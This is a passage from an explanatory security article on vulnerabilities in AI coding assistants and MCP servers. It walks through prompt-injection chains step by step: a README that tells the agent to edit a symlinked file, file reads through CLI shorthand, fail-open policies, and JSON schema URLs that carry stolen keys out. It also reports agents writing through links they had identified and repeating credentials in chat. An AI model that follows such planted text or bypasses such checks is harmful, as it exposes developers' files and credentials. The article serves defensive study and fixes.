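Brett Gustafson of the AI security company Lakera was among those who reported the Cursor flaw. According to Lakera, Cursor 1.7 converts paths to a standard form and ignores case when comparing them. On a Linux system that treats "Data" and "data" as different folders, ignoring case can at worst cause an unnecessary prompt for a protected file. Ignoring case in a list of allowed folders could open a folder the user never approved, so a developer cannot copy Cursor's fix unchanged to that kind of list.

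Lakera concludes that protections should consider an action's intent and not just its syntax. This case gives that conclusion little support. Cursor already identified sensitive files by name, and comparing the names more accurately fixed the flaw. A system that judged intent would probably rely on a model, which an attacker could try to mislead.

The most recent and least explained of these flaws is in the AWS Transform MCP Server, which runs on a developer's machine and lets an assistant start code-conversion jobs and download the results. AWS's *CVE-2026-18953*, published on 5 August 2026, states that one of the server's tools could save files outside the intended working folder, which "could lead to local code execution". AWS credits Drew Raines and offers no workaround. It tells users to install version 0.1.5 and asks anyone who maintains a modified copy to add the fix.

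AWS does not say whether the server compared paths badly, followed a link or made no check. MITRE's *Improper limitation of a pathname to a restricted directory in aws-transform-mcp-server* (2026) adds only the general category, CWE-22, and does not mention possible code execution. In the same record, CISA lists exploitation as "none". Amazon rated the flaw "medium" under CVSS 4.0 and "high" under CVSS 3.1, so a company that promptly installs only "high" fixes could miss it if it uses the 4.0 score.

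AWS describes the attacker as a "context-dependent actor", which gives users little idea of who could exploit the flaw. Its July bulletin on a similar flaw, *CVE-2026-15415* (2026), was clearer. It describes the attacker as someone "who can influence the MCP agent", which could include the author of a file the agent reads. That flaw was in an MCP server for AWS HealthOmics, a service for analysing biological data, and AWS fixed it in version 0.0.36 of the server.

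## AWS API MCP Server: files read with file access switched off

The AWS API MCP Server could read files even after its user had switched off file access, because it did not check some paths. AWS disclosed this flaw, CVE-2026-4270, on 16 March 2026. The Filesystem server, by contrast, checked every path that the model requested but compared some of them wrongly.

### How the server handles files

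The AWS API MCP Server is an open-source program that lets an AI assistant manage a user's AWS account. If a developer asks which virtual machines the company is running, the model writes a command for the AWS Command Line Interface (CLI), which controls AWS services through typed commands. The server checks the command and runs it with the developer's AWS credentials. According to AWS's documentation, the server runs only valid AWS CLI commands and blocks a few of those because they start other programs in risky ways.

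Many of these commands use files on the developer's machine. An upload to Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, has to read a file, and a download has to write one. The server therefore has a setting for file access with three values, described in AWS's *CVE-2026-4270* (2026):

- "workdir", the default, limits file operations to one working folder.
- "unrestricted" allows them anywhere on the machine.
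- "no-access" blocks all arguments that are paths to local files, so a command that needs such a file fails.

AWS (2025) advertised improved file system controls when it announced version 1.0.0 on 1 October 2025. That version contained the flaw, which dates from version 0.2.14.

### A second way to name a file

The AWS CLI can read the value of many parameters from a file. AWS describes this in its manual as a convenience for long or complex values, such as certificates. It also works in shorthand, a compact notation for parameters with several parts, where a small change in punctuation makes the CLI treat a value as a file's location instead of literal text.

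The server's file setting did not cover this notation. Varonis (2026), the data security company that found the flaw, describes an attack that works roughly as follows:

1. Someone sends the server a command that attaches a label to a virtual machine. In shorthand, the command gives a local file as the source of the label's text.
2. The server looks for file paths in the places it knows, finds none and accepts the command.
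3. The server reads the file while processing the command.
4. The contents are not in the expected format, so the command fails.
5. The server returns an error message that includes the contents.

Neither AWS's bulletin nor Varonis's account explains how the check worked, so step 2 is an inference from AWS's classification of the flaw. Varonis demonstrated the other steps. With the setting on "no-access", the attack produced an error message containing a system file that lists the machine's user accounts. The researchers sent the command through a debugging tool, without a model, so the test does not show how easily a stranger's text could lead a model to request that command.

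Removing the file's contents from the error message would have fixed only part of the problem. If the command had succeeded, the CLI would presumably have sent the contents to AWS as the label's text, and anyone allowed to read the label could have seen them.

Amazon classified the flaw as CWE-424, improper protection of an alternate path. MITRE's *CWE-424* defines this as a failure to protect all the paths a user can take to something restricted. A "path" here is a way of reaching something, not a location on a disk. The server offered at least two ways to reach a file and guarded only one. MITRE places this weakness under the broader "Not Using Complete Mediation". Complete mediation is the principle that a program should check every access to a protected resource, however the request arrives.

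The server checked the command's text before the CLI interpreted it, so it did not detect the file path. Comparing canonical paths, as the repaired Filesystem server does, would therefore not have helped. A check when the CLI opens a file would have covered both notations and any that AWS adds later.

### The user's files and the operator's files

When the server runs on a developer's own machine, it exposes files that the developer can already open. The flaw therefore matters mainly when indirect prompt injection leads the model to request such a command, for example through a log containing text that a stranger typed into a website. The contents of a private file would then enter the model's input, and the model could pass them on through another tool. AWS's documentation advises users not to connect the server to such logs or other sources of untrusted data.

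AWS also runs a hosted service, the AWS MCP Server. Varonis reproduced the flaw there, in an account that belonged to AWS. The file came from AWS's own machine, and a customer could have requested it directly, without misleading a model.

| | Server on the developer's machine | AWS's hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Whose files the flaw exposed | The developer's | AWS's |
| Who could exploit it | Someone whose text the model follows | A customer who has logged in |
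| Who has to install the fix | The developer | AWS |

Varonis warns that reading files this way could give an attacker credentials from the host, but it does not report finding any. The hosted service cannot reach customers' local disks, so they first upload files to their own S3 storage, and the service sometimes makes a temporary copy. According to AWS's documentation, hardware-backed isolation separates these copies by customer, and the temporary storage lasts no more than eight hours. If AWS already had this isolation in place when Varonis ran its test, one customer probably could not have read another's files.

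In its bulletin, AWS tells users to install version 1.3.9, which fixes the flaw for people who run the server themselves. The bulletin offers no workaround and does not mention the hosted service. Varonis thanks AWS for a quick repair, but neither company says when AWS fixed the hosted service.

The severity scores also don't cover the hosted service. Amazon rated the flaw 6.8 under CVSS 4.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-4270 Detail* (2026), and GitLab's *CVE-2026-4270* (2026) lists 5.5 under version 3.1, both "medium". The vectors describe a local attack that needs some action from a user, which fits a developer's laptop but not a customer connecting to AWS's servers over the internet.

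According to AWS's documentation for version 1.5.0, from August 2026, the file setting still covers only paths given directly in the command. If one of those files refers to other files, the CLI opens them without the server checking where they are. With "no-access", the server should refuse the first file, so this gap mainly affects the default setting. AWS also says that the server has no sandbox and recommends moving to the hosted service.

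### A policy that stayed off after a failed start

Users can also give the server a security policy, a file that lists AWS commands the server must refuse and others that need the user's consent. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026), published on 23 July, describes a flaw that could switch this policy off. At startup, the server loads the data it needs to enforce the policy. If loading failed, affected versions kept running and skipped the policy check on every command until someone restarted the server.

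AWS's advice on workarounds mentions a poor connection at start-up as one possible cause. Suppose a developer has forbidden the command for deleting a database, but starts the server on a weak connection and the data fails to load. If the connection recovers and the model then issues the command by mistake, the server will run it if the developer's credentials allow it. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3549* (2026), the server skips the check silently, so the developer would have little reason to suspect a problem.

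A check fails open if an error in it leaves the restricted action allowed, and fails closed if the error leaves the action blocked. MITRE's *CWE-636* explains that designers typically let a product fail open to keep it working and to save on administration and support. Amazon classified this flaw as the narrower *CWE-455*, in which a program neither exits nor changes its operation after a security-relevant error at start-up. The Filesystem server's link check also failed open, because its error-handling code replaced a refusal with a weaker check.

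Failing closed would have caused little disruption here, although in general it can let a small fault stop all work. Nearly everything the server does requires a connection to AWS, so a developer whose connection was too poor to load the policy data could not have done much with the server anyway. At worst, they would have had to restart it after a brief interruption.

The flaw affected versions 0.2.13 to 1.3.46, and AWS fixed it in 1.3.47. AWS does not say whether the new version refuses to start without the data or starts and refuses commands. AWS says in its bulletin that "fail-closed modes" would have prevented the bypass but does not name them, so users of older versions cannot tell from the bulletin whether they had one switched on. AWS credits Lav Kumar Vishwakarma, an independent researcher.

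Amazon rated this flaw 7.3 ("high") under CVSS 4.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-16584 Detail* (2026). The file flaw could only reveal data, but a command that the policy should have stopped might also change or delete it. In its score, Amazon assumed that the attack needs particular conditions, since an attacker has to find a server that did not start correctly.

### A read-only mode that allowed writing

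AWS's MCP server for DocumentDB, a database that stores records as documents, has a read-only mode that should let a model read data without changing it. AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026), published on 5 August, explains that one kind of query could still write data in that mode.

The query is an aggregation pipeline, a series of stages that each work on the previous stage's results. A shop might use one to select last year's orders, group them by month and add up the totals. Most stages only read, but the server's read-only check missed the two that can save their results in the database, where they may replace existing data.

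MongoDB, whose query language DocumentDB supports, had the same gap in its own MCP server. *Potential Write operations in Read Mode through aggregation pipeline stages* explains that the server allowed pipelines in read-only mode because people usually think of them as a way to read data. The proposed fix was to check each pipeline and reject the two stages that can write data. The report asked for the same restriction in the data export tool, which also made those writes possible.

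AWS fixed the DocumentDB server in version 1.0.12. The CVE record, MITRE's *Incorrect authorization in the aggregation pipeline tool* (2026), links to a release dated 8 April 2026, four months before the bulletin. The record gives a CVSS 4.0 score of 5.7 ("medium"), and CISA's entry lists exploitation as "none".

### Blocking routes or removing the ability

All three limits were checks inside a program that could still do what the checks were meant to prevent. Any other protection depended on the program's permissions.

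| Limit | What it missed | What could still stop the action |
|---|---|---|
| File setting of the AWS API MCP Server | Files named in shorthand | The file permissions of the account running the server |
| Security policy of the same server | Every command after a failed start | The permissions of the AWS credentials |
| Read-only mode of the DocumentDB server | Two stages that write | The permissions of the database user |

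AWS's workaround for the DocumentDB flaw relies on the permissions in the last column. AWS gives two workarounds for the policy flaw, which are to rely on those permissions or to restart the server once the connection is working again. A user can give the API server credentials that permit only reading. AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM) system, which decides what each set of credentials may do, then refuses a deletion even if the server requests it. A DocumentDB user without write permission cannot save the results of a pipeline. Permissions help much less with the file flaw, because a local server runs under the developer's own account, which can open nearly all of the developer's files.

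Anyone who blocks routes one by one has to know them all. The AWS API MCP Server supports every command in the latest version of the AWS CLI, so its maintainers have to keep up with a large command language that other people extend. Its security policy also requires users to know the commands they want to block. The policy matches commands exactly and accepts no wildcards, so a user who wants to forbid all deletions has to list each deletion command separately.

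Three AWS bulletins from September 2026 describe further gaps in read-only modes, in servers for SQL databases. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) attributes a flaw in the PostgreSQL server to an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a second flaw in that server, which could let a stranger's text run operating system commands on the machine hosting the database if the customer managed that machine. In the MySQL server, comments inside a statement could get it past the read-only check. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls that server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says that the effective boundary is the database user's permissions.

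Removing an ability from the process also blocks routes that nobody has thought of. The hosted service cannot expose a developer's private files through an overlooked notation, because those files are on another computer. Companies that use the service can also set organisation-wide rules outside the server. On its security blog, AWS gives the example of letting agents read from S3 storage through the service but not delete from it.

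But a process must keep the abilities it needs for its work. AWS's documentation includes a set-up that runs the local server in a container, where it can normally read only its own files and any folders the user shares with it. These operating-system limits would have stopped the shorthand from reading the developer's other projects. But the set-up also shares the folder that holds the developer's AWS credentials, because the server has to log in, so the flaw could still have exposed those keys in an affected version. Narrower permissions on the keys would then have limited the damage.

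A database's own permission checks can also fail. Debian's *CVE-2026-18704* describes a flaw in MongoDB's database server, a separate product from DocumentDB, that could let a user with only read permission write data. The cause was an aggregation stage intended for internal use, which outside programs could reach without a proper permission check. An MCP server that refused only the two known writing stages would have let this one through, but one that accepted only stages its developers had judged harmless would probably have refused it. A check in the MCP server can therefore still be useful when the database enforces its own permissions.

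## Six coding assistants: approval prompts that named the wrong file

An approval prompt gives the developer a last check before a risky action. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, describes how a stranger's project could defeat this check in six products: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. In all six, the agent could change a file outside the workspace. Some products showed a prompt that named a different file, some showed the prompt too late, and one showed no prompt.

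### How Wiz tested the assistants

The researchers made a small repository containing what looked like a settings file. It was a symbolic link, the kind of redirecting entry that also defeated the Filesystem server, and it pointed to a sensitive file in the user's home folder. The README contained instructions for the agent to add text to the settings file. The user only had to ask the assistant to set up the project or follow the README.

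In the most serious version of the test, the link pointed to the file that lists which keys can log in to the computer remotely, so the text the agent added gave the attacker lasting access without a password. In another version, the link pointed to a command shell start-up file, which runs each time the user opens a terminal.

An ordinary clone is enough to deliver the link. According to Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026), a study of a related attack, cloning recreates such links on macOS and Linux without special rights, while Windows requires developer mode or administrator rights.

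Wiz gives no success rates, so its tests show that the attack was possible in each product but not how often the models followed the README. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reported no evidence that attackers had used the attack.

### Three separate failures

All six products followed the link and wrote to a file outside the workspace. To prevent this, a tool has to compare the file's canonical path with the workspace before it writes.

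The approval prompts in Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity also showed the link's name instead of its real target, so even a developer who read them carefully would have approved the wrong file.

Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote the change to disk before the user could answer, and the buttons they displayed could only undo it. By the time the user clicks, an attacker may have logged in or a start-up file may have run. Augment did not ask beforehand or offer an undo button.

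| Product | What the user saw | When the product changed the file |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button | Before the button appeared |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | After the user approved |
| Augment | No prompt | Without waiting for the user |
| Cursor | The proposed changes, under the link's name | After the user clicked "Accept" |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | After the user approved |
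| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons | Before the buttons appeared |

Augment also followed links when reading files. In Wiz's test, it opened a file of fake AWS credentials outside the project and repeated them in the chat.

Windsurf needed to show the real path on its buttons and to wait for an answer before writing. If it had only shown the real path, the user would have seen it after the write had already happened. If it had only waited, the user would still have seen the link's name and probably clicked "Accept".

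### CWE-451, a misleading interface

Wiz classifies the wrong name in the prompt as CWE-451, which MITRE defines as a user interface that does not properly represent critical information, so that someone can obscure or fake the information or its source. Common forms include showing an incorrect indicator, such as a browser padlock on an insecure page, cutting off the dangerous end of a long file name, and using look-alike letters from another alphabet.

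One of MITRE's examples closely matches the Claude Code case. In that example, an application asked for permission to use a file but removed certain control characters from the name it displayed, so the user could grant access to a different file from the one shown.

The vendors do not use this category in their public records. Cursor's record lists its flaw as link following, and AWS's bulletin describes a missing check on symbolic links. Someone who searches vulnerability records for misleading approval prompts would find neither. MITRE notes that researchers have often studied such problems in web browsers, but that it knows of no effort to classify them by type of interface flaw.

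### When the model had identified the target

In three of the products, the model's own text identified the link or the real file. Claude Code's reasoning included the words "this is a symbolic link to the Claude settings file", but the approval prompt that followed read "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Amazon Q's reasoning also identified the link, and the agent wrote through it anyway. Augment's chat output described the supposed project file as a configuration file for zsh, a command shell, and the agent then changed it.

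Wiz attributes the same sentence about zsh to both Claude Code and Augment, so one attribution may be a mistake. The other quotation is enough to support the finding about Claude Code.

According to Wiz, the agent had identified the real file, but the user was unaware of it. This probably happens because the harness builds the approval prompt from the path in the model's request and does not use the model's reasoning. Copying the reasoning into the prompt would be a poor fix, because the model may miss a link and a stranger's text can influence what it writes. The harness can get the real path from the operating system instead.

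### Fixes and status

Wiz reported the flaws between 12 February and 5 March 2026. AWS, Cursor and Google each took about three months to release a fix.

| Product | Reported | Vendor's response | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14 February | Rejected on 15 February; the command-line tool now shows the real target | None |
| Augment | 12 and 14 February | Acknowledged on 24 February; no fix by 8 July | None |
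| Google Antigravity | 26 February | Fixed on 22 May | Under consideration in July |
| Cursor | 27 February | Fixed in version 3.0 | CVE-2026-50549 |
| Windsurf | 2 March | Acknowledged on 23 June; no fix by 8 July | None |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | Fixed on 27 May in language server 1.69.0 | CVE-2026-12958 |

The AWS bulletin on CVE-2026-12958 also covers CVE-2026-12957, the flaw that let Amazon Q start a project's MCP servers without asking. AWS lists the first safe plugin versions as 2.20 for VS Code, 4.3 for JetBrains, 2.7.4 for Eclipse and 1.94.0.0 for Visual Studio. AWS does not mention in the bulletin that Amazon Q wrote the file before the user could respond, so users cannot tell whether the plugin now waits for an answer before other edits or only checks where links lead.

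Wiz describes a Cursor user who clicked "Accept" under the wrong file name, but in the public record, MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), Cursor does not ask the user. Cursor tried to find the file's canonical path before writing. If that failed, for example because the file did not exist yet, it used the original path and wrote without approval. This check failed open, much like the link check in the Filesystem server. An attacker could use it to replace the helper program that runs Cursor's sandbox, so that later commands ran without the sandbox.

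Both accounts may be correct if the same weak check could fail in two ways. The flaw has a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3 ("critical") in the record, and CISA's entry lists exploitation as "none". The record does not specify whether Cursor 3.0 now shows the real target when it asks the user to accept a change.

Wiz has an interest in how these responses look because Google owns it, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* points out. Wiz credits Google with engaging constructively and criticises some of Google's competitors. However, the records from AWS and Cursor confirm that links could lead their products out of the workspace.

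### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic closed Wiz's report as "informative" and replied that the case "falls outside our current threat model". A threat model is a description of the attackers and situations that a product is meant to withstand. The argument has four steps:

1. Before a session starts, the user must confirm that they trust the folder.
2. In Wiz's test, the user also approved the edit at a permission prompt.
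3. A user who has made both decisions is responsible for the result.
4. Claude Code is therefore not meant to protect the user from a malicious link in that folder.

Anthropic states the first two premises and the conclusion. The third is how Wiz understands the position, and the conclusion needs it.

Wiz does not dispute the first premise, but trusting a folder does not obviously cover a file outside it. Claude Code itself requires separate approval before its file tools write outside the starting folder. Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point Research had also expected further questions after the trust prompt.

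In its main reply, to the second premise, Wiz argues that informed consent requires accurate information, and that a user who sees only the name of a project file cannot make a meaningful decision about the file behind it. Claude Code made a different edit from the one the user approved, and Wiz calls such consent "formally present but substantively empty".

Anthropic's position is stronger as a general view of what it means to trust a folder, because a trusted project can also do harm in other ways, such as through its tests. No vendor can promise that a prompt will catch every trick. Wiz accepts that the position is coherent and says it has no definitive answer about who should recognise a malicious workspace.

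But if trust in the folder settled the matter, Claude Code would have no reason to show a second prompt about the edit. Once it does ask, the user will reasonably rely on what the prompt shows. Anthropic can decide which reports qualify for its reward programme, but the file name in the prompt was still wrong.

Wiz also points out that most of the vendors that took a position treated the problem as a vulnerability. The responses to a related attack weaken that point. Adversa AI reported in May 2026 that users of six command-line agents could also be led to approve an action that changed a different file from the one shown. Google had fixed Antigravity after Wiz's report, but it declined Adversa's report for Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI. It described the attack as users attacking themselves and treated explicit approval as intended behaviour. OpenAI closed the report on Codex as a false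 positive because the user had approved the command. Anthropic rejected Adversa's report as out of scope, and Cursor called it a duplicate. xAI and GitHub had not replied by publication.

### When Claude Code began to show the real target

Wiz found that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 onwards resolved links and warned the user before writing to sensitive files. When Wiz asked whether this change was connected with its report, it received a reply declining to comment, which Anthropic later described as automatic. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that the link warning for edits and writes had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Anthropic attributed the change to its own internal review.

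The public evidence is inconclusive. Wiz lists version 2.1.42, which is newer than 2.1.32, as affected, and its screenshot shows an edit prompt without a warning. Anthropic's release notes for 5 February do not mention a link warning, although release notes often leave out small changes. The first version of the warning may have covered only some files or situations. Neither company has explained the discrepancy.

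Adversa AI saw a change between versions 2.1.128 and 2.1.129, which is compatible with Anthropic's date because Adversa AI tested a shell command, while Anthropic's statement concerns the prompt for the editing tools. In early June, according to Anthropic (2026), version 2.1.160 also began prompting users before it wrote to shell start-up files and other files that can run code, even if they had chosen to accept edits automatically.

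These changes may not have reached Claude Code's extension for VS Code, which has more than 30 million installations. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), a Korean news report of 17 November, describes a security researcher's finding that in version 2.1.322 the extension's approval prompt still did not show where a symbolic link led. The command-line tool did show it. Anthropic closed the researcher's report as "informative" too. According to the researcher, the company replied that the prompt is a sufficient safeguard and that the details it displays are not part of the security control.

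The researcher asked why the extension requests approval for links at all if trusting a folder includes trusting its links. The researcher also pointed out that a harmful link could reach a folder after it was trusted, through a colleague's hijacked account. Until there is a fix, the researcher advises users to check a path's real location in a terminal before approving a request, and to refuse if that location is outside the folders they meant to allow.

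### Link flaws that Anthropic did accept

Anthropic has treated other problems with links in Claude Code as vulnerabilities, and they help to show where it draws the line.

- GCVE's *GHSA-4Q92-RFM6-2CQX* (2026), published on 6 February, describes a flaw in which Claude Code could read a file through a link even though the user had explicitly denied access to that file.
- Intruder describes a flaw, fixed in version 2.1.64, in which a sandboxed program could create a link and Claude Code's own file tool then wrote through it without asking.
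- Jha, in *Breaking the Workspace Boundary*, describes a flaw on macOS in which a program from the project redirected an edit after Claude Code had checked the path.

Jha, of the security company CodeAnt AI, tested Claude Code version 2.1.217 in a mode that automatically approves edits inside the project. Claude Code ran the project's tests in a sandbox, which stopped them from writing outside the project folder, but its editing tool ran outside the sandbox. A program started by the tests could wait for Claude Code's last check and then replace a folder on the file's path with a link. The text of the path stayed the same, but the edit changed a file outside the project. This worked in three consecutive runs, while a direct request to edit the same file failed.

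Anthropic rated this flaw "high", with a score of 7.7. Jha could not confirm a fix when writing, but Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a matching one in version 2.1.251. *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox* (rulestack, 2026) lists what appears to be the same flaw under the number CVE-2026-88968.

In all three cases that Anthropic accepted, Claude Code acted without asking or against a rule the user had set. In the cases Anthropic rejected, the user had clicked "yes". Anthropic therefore seems to decide based on whether the user gave an approval, not whether the prompt described the action correctly.

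### An answer that did not come from the user

An approval prompt can also fail when it describes the action correctly but accepts an answer from someone other than the user. AWS's *CVE-2026-9255*, published on 22 May 2026, describes such a flaw in Kiro CLI.

Developers often pipe text into a command-line tool, sending it a file or another program's output as input. A developer of the temperature library might pipe a test log into Kiro CLI and ask why a test failed. Command-line programs commonly receive piped text through the same channel as the user's typing. Kiro CLI did not check where the answer to its approval prompt came from, so crafted text in the log could count as the developer's "yes". The agent could then use any tool, including the one that runs shell commands.

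AWS describes the attacker as a "local actor", but its workaround mentions piping content from "untrusted sources". The text could therefore come from a stranger, such as whoever wrote the failing test. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9255* (2026) lists scores of 8.4 under CVSS 4.0 and 7.8 under version 3, both "high".

Version 1.28.0 fixes the flaw. AWS does not describe the fix, but an obvious one is to accept approvals only from the user's terminal. Users of older versions can start the tool in non-interactive mode, which turns off the approval prompts so that piped text cannot answer them.

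### What a prompt must show, and when

Wiz recommends that tools resolve links before they display a prompt, warn clearly if the real path is outside the workspace, and never write before the user has agreed. With the lessons from Jha's report and from Kiro CLI, a safe edit has five steps:

1. The tool finds the file's canonical path.
2. It refuses the edit if a rule forbids changes to that file.
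3. It shows the user the canonical path and the proposed change.
4. It waits for an answer that can only have come from the user.
5. It writes to the file it showed, even if the original path now leads somewhere else.

Suppose units.json in the temperature library is a link to Ana's shell start-up file. The prompt "Edit units.json?" gives her no reason to refuse. She could make an informed decision if the prompt showed that units.json links to a file outside the project whose commands run whenever she opens a terminal. The explanation matters as well as the path, because many developers would not recognise every sensitive file by name.

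The important information also has to be easy to see. In Claude Code 2.1.129, Adversa AI found a prompt that did not directly warn that an edit concerned the folder holding the user's login keys. The folder's name appeared only in the second answer, which offered permanent access to it. A user who quickly chose the plain "Yes" could miss it. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic changed a related screen, which lists recently blocked actions, so that users can approve an action only if they can read it in full. That change seems inconsistent with the view that the details in a prompt are not part of the security control.

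Shell commands make the third step harder because a command's text may not show which files it will change. Adversa AI recommends that tools treat copying, moving and redirecting output as writes, and apply the editing tool's path checks to them. This would cover common commands, but a script can still change files that its name does not indicate.

For the fifth step, Jha recommends using file descriptors for folders as well, so that the tool opens each folder on the path, keeps it open and writes relative to the folders it has checked.

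Users see even an accurate prompt among many routine ones. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that, in a week of interactive Kiro CLI sessions, the tool asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions and users approved 97.1% of these requests. They therefore refused about five of every thousand actions. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not show that users were careless, but a prompt with an ordinary file name would look like all the others. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned the prompts off from the start.

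Kiro's new feature uses a language model to review actions that the user's rules do not cover. The model approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers the rest to the user. It needs the canonical path as much as a human reviewer does, because the link's name would look harmless to either one.

Tools can also refuse some edits without asking the user. Since 30 October, Claude Code has had an optional setting that makes its file-editing tools reject every path outside the working folders, regardless of the user's automatic approvals. Wiz's links led outside the project, so this setting should block them. It would not block a link to a sensitive settings file inside the project, and the release note does not describe it as covering shell commands.

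## Ordinary editor features that sent out data or started programs

A coding agent that never writes outside the project can still leak a developer's data or start an attacker's program, because editors react to some project files as soon as they change. In December 2025, security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a study of this problem. Over six months, he found more than 30 flaws in AI-powered IDEs and the coding assistants that plug into them, 24 of which have CVE numbers. The affected products include Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Cline and JetBrains' Junie. Marzouk told The Hacker News that several general attack methods had affected "each and every AI IDE tested".

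### From a permitted edit to an unexpected action

In these attacks, a stranger's text misleads the model. The agent then does something that needs no approval, usually writing a file inside the project, and an older editor feature reacts to that file. The agent is allowed to write to the project because that is its job. The editor treats the file as trusted because its designers built the feature when the person editing a trusted project was the developer or a colleague. Neither the agent's write permission nor the editor's trust in project files accounts for a stranger whose text can steer the agent's edits.

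The Hacker News distinguishes these attacks from earlier ones in which an agent changed its own configuration, as Kiro's agent did with its list of approved commands. The two kinds overlap, since Marzouk's findings include CVE-2025-53773, which let Copilot turn on its own automatic approval, and the tasks file that Cymulate used against Kiro is an ordinary editor feature. The distinction still matters when fixing these flaws, because a vendor can protect all of the agent's own settings and overlook an editor setting unrelated to AI.

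Ten of the 24 CVEs concern three editor features.

| Product | Schema download | Setting that names a program | Workspace file for several folders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | CVE-2025-49150 | CVE-2025-54130 | CVE-2025-61590 |
| Roo Code | CVE-2025-53097 | CVE-2025-53536 | CVE-2025-58372 |
| GitHub Copilot | Affected, no CVE | CVE-2025-53773 | CVE-2025-64660 |
| JetBrains Junie | CVE-2025-58335 | Not listed | Not listed |
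| Zed | Not listed | CVE-2025-55012 | Not listed |
| Kiro | Affected, no CVE | Not listed | Not listed |
| Claude Code | Security warning | Security warning | Not listed |

"Not listed" does not mean that a product was safe, only that The Hacker News does not name it for that feature.

### A schema download that carries data out

JSON is a text format that many programs use for settings and data. A schema is a separate file that describes what a JSON file may contain, for example that a temperature must be a number. A JSON file can give the web address of its schema, and many editors download the schema automatically so that they can underline mistakes and suggest values.

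A web address can also carry data, because the server that receives a request sees the address requested. Suppose the temperature library's folder contains a file with a private key for a weather service. The attack would work as follows:

1. The developer gives the agent a task, and the agent reads a stranger's text while working on it.
2. The model follows the text and reads the file with the key.
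3. The agent writes a JSON file whose schema address includes the key.
4. The editor requests the schema from that address.
5. The attacker's server records the request, including the key.

The server doesn't have to return a schema. Web addresses have practical length limits, so one request can hold a key or a password but not a large file, although an agent could send more by writing several JSON files. Restricting which sites the agent may contact doesn't help, and neither does sandboxing its shell commands, because the editor makes the request.

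For the attack to work, the user only has to bring the hostile text into the conversation, for instance by pasting a link or text with invisible characters. The text can also arrive through an MCP server that relays outside content. If the tool asks before every edit, the user also has to approve a JSON file that looks normal apart from its long schema address.

Vendors could break this chain by limiting what the agent reads or what the editor downloads. According to Cursor's CVE record, its flaw came from a default setting that allowed schema downloads, and version 0.51.0 fixed it. Roo Code is an agent that runs as a VS Code extension. According to its record, the flaw was in a search tool that ignored the user's ban on reading files outside the workspace, and the developers fixed it in version 3.20.3. Junie's flaw also involved a search tool. Fixing a search tool keeps the agent from reading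 secrets elsewhere on the machine, but the editor could still send out a key stored in the project.

Anthropic responded with a security warning for Claude Code users. The download presumably comes from whichever editor has the same folder open, since Claude Code's terminal version is not an editor. Anthropic cannot switch off a feature in another company's editor, but a warning relies on the developer to notice the problem.

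### Settings that name a program

Editors often run outside programs to check code or record changes. VS Code, for example, can run the PHP interpreter to look for errors in PHP files, and it reads the interpreter's location from a setting. JetBrains editors store Git's location in a similar way. If an agent changes either location to point to a harmful file in the project, the editor runs that file the next time it needs the interpreter or Git.

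VS Code's Restricted Mode gives no protection here, because the developer has already trusted the folder and the agent adds the setting later.

The attack works only if the agent can write files without asking. The affected tools allowed this by default inside the workspace, so the code could run without any action by the user and without reopening the project, according to The Hacker News. But the user must first have started a task that exposes the agent to the attacker's text.

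According to the CVE record, Cursor asked before its agent edited an existing hidden settings file, but not before the agent created a new one. An attacker could use this gap in any project that did not yet have an editor settings file. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.9. According to Roo Code's record, the attack worked only if the user had turned on automatic approval for writing, and it was fixed in version 3.22.6. Zed's agent could bypass a permission check and change the project's configuration, which Zed fixed in version 0.197.3. Anthropic again issued a security warning.

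### Workspaces with several root folders

A developer may want to open several folders together, such as those of a website and the temperature library it uses. VS Code lists these root folders (the top folder of each project) in a workspace file, which can also hold settings for all of them, including the settings that name a program.

An agent that could no longer change the ordinary settings file could therefore put the same setting in the workspace file. Cursor's CVE record describes this flaw as a way around the fix for the previous one. According to the record, VS Code creates a workspace file automatically when developers open several folders without saving the arrangement, so they may not know it exists. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.7.

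Before version 3.26.0, Roo Code similarly protected the editor settings folder but not workspace files. The record of this flaw describes a somewhat slower attack than the one The Hacker News reports. In this slower version, the agent adds a task to the workspace file, and the editor runs it when the user next opens the workspace. In both products and in GitHub Copilot, the attack again depended on the agent being able to write files without approval.

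The list of folders creates a second risk. Many tools let the agent edit anything in the workspace without asking, and the workspace file defines which folders the workspace contains. If an agent can add the user's home folder to the list, and the tool accepts the change, the tool will treat the files in that folder as part of the workspace. Even a flawless check of canonical paths would not detect this, because the tool would be comparing them with a list that the agent had written. This risk follows from the design, but the vendors have not confirmed it, and the published descriptions of these three CVEs concern the settings in the workspace file rather than the list of folders.

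### Why products built on one editor share a flaw

Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are built on VS Code's source code, while Roo Code, Cline and GitHub Copilot run inside VS Code as extensions. An attacker who finds a VS Code feature to exploit can therefore try it in all six. The attacker may need to adapt the instructions to each model and its tools, but the editor handles the file the same way.

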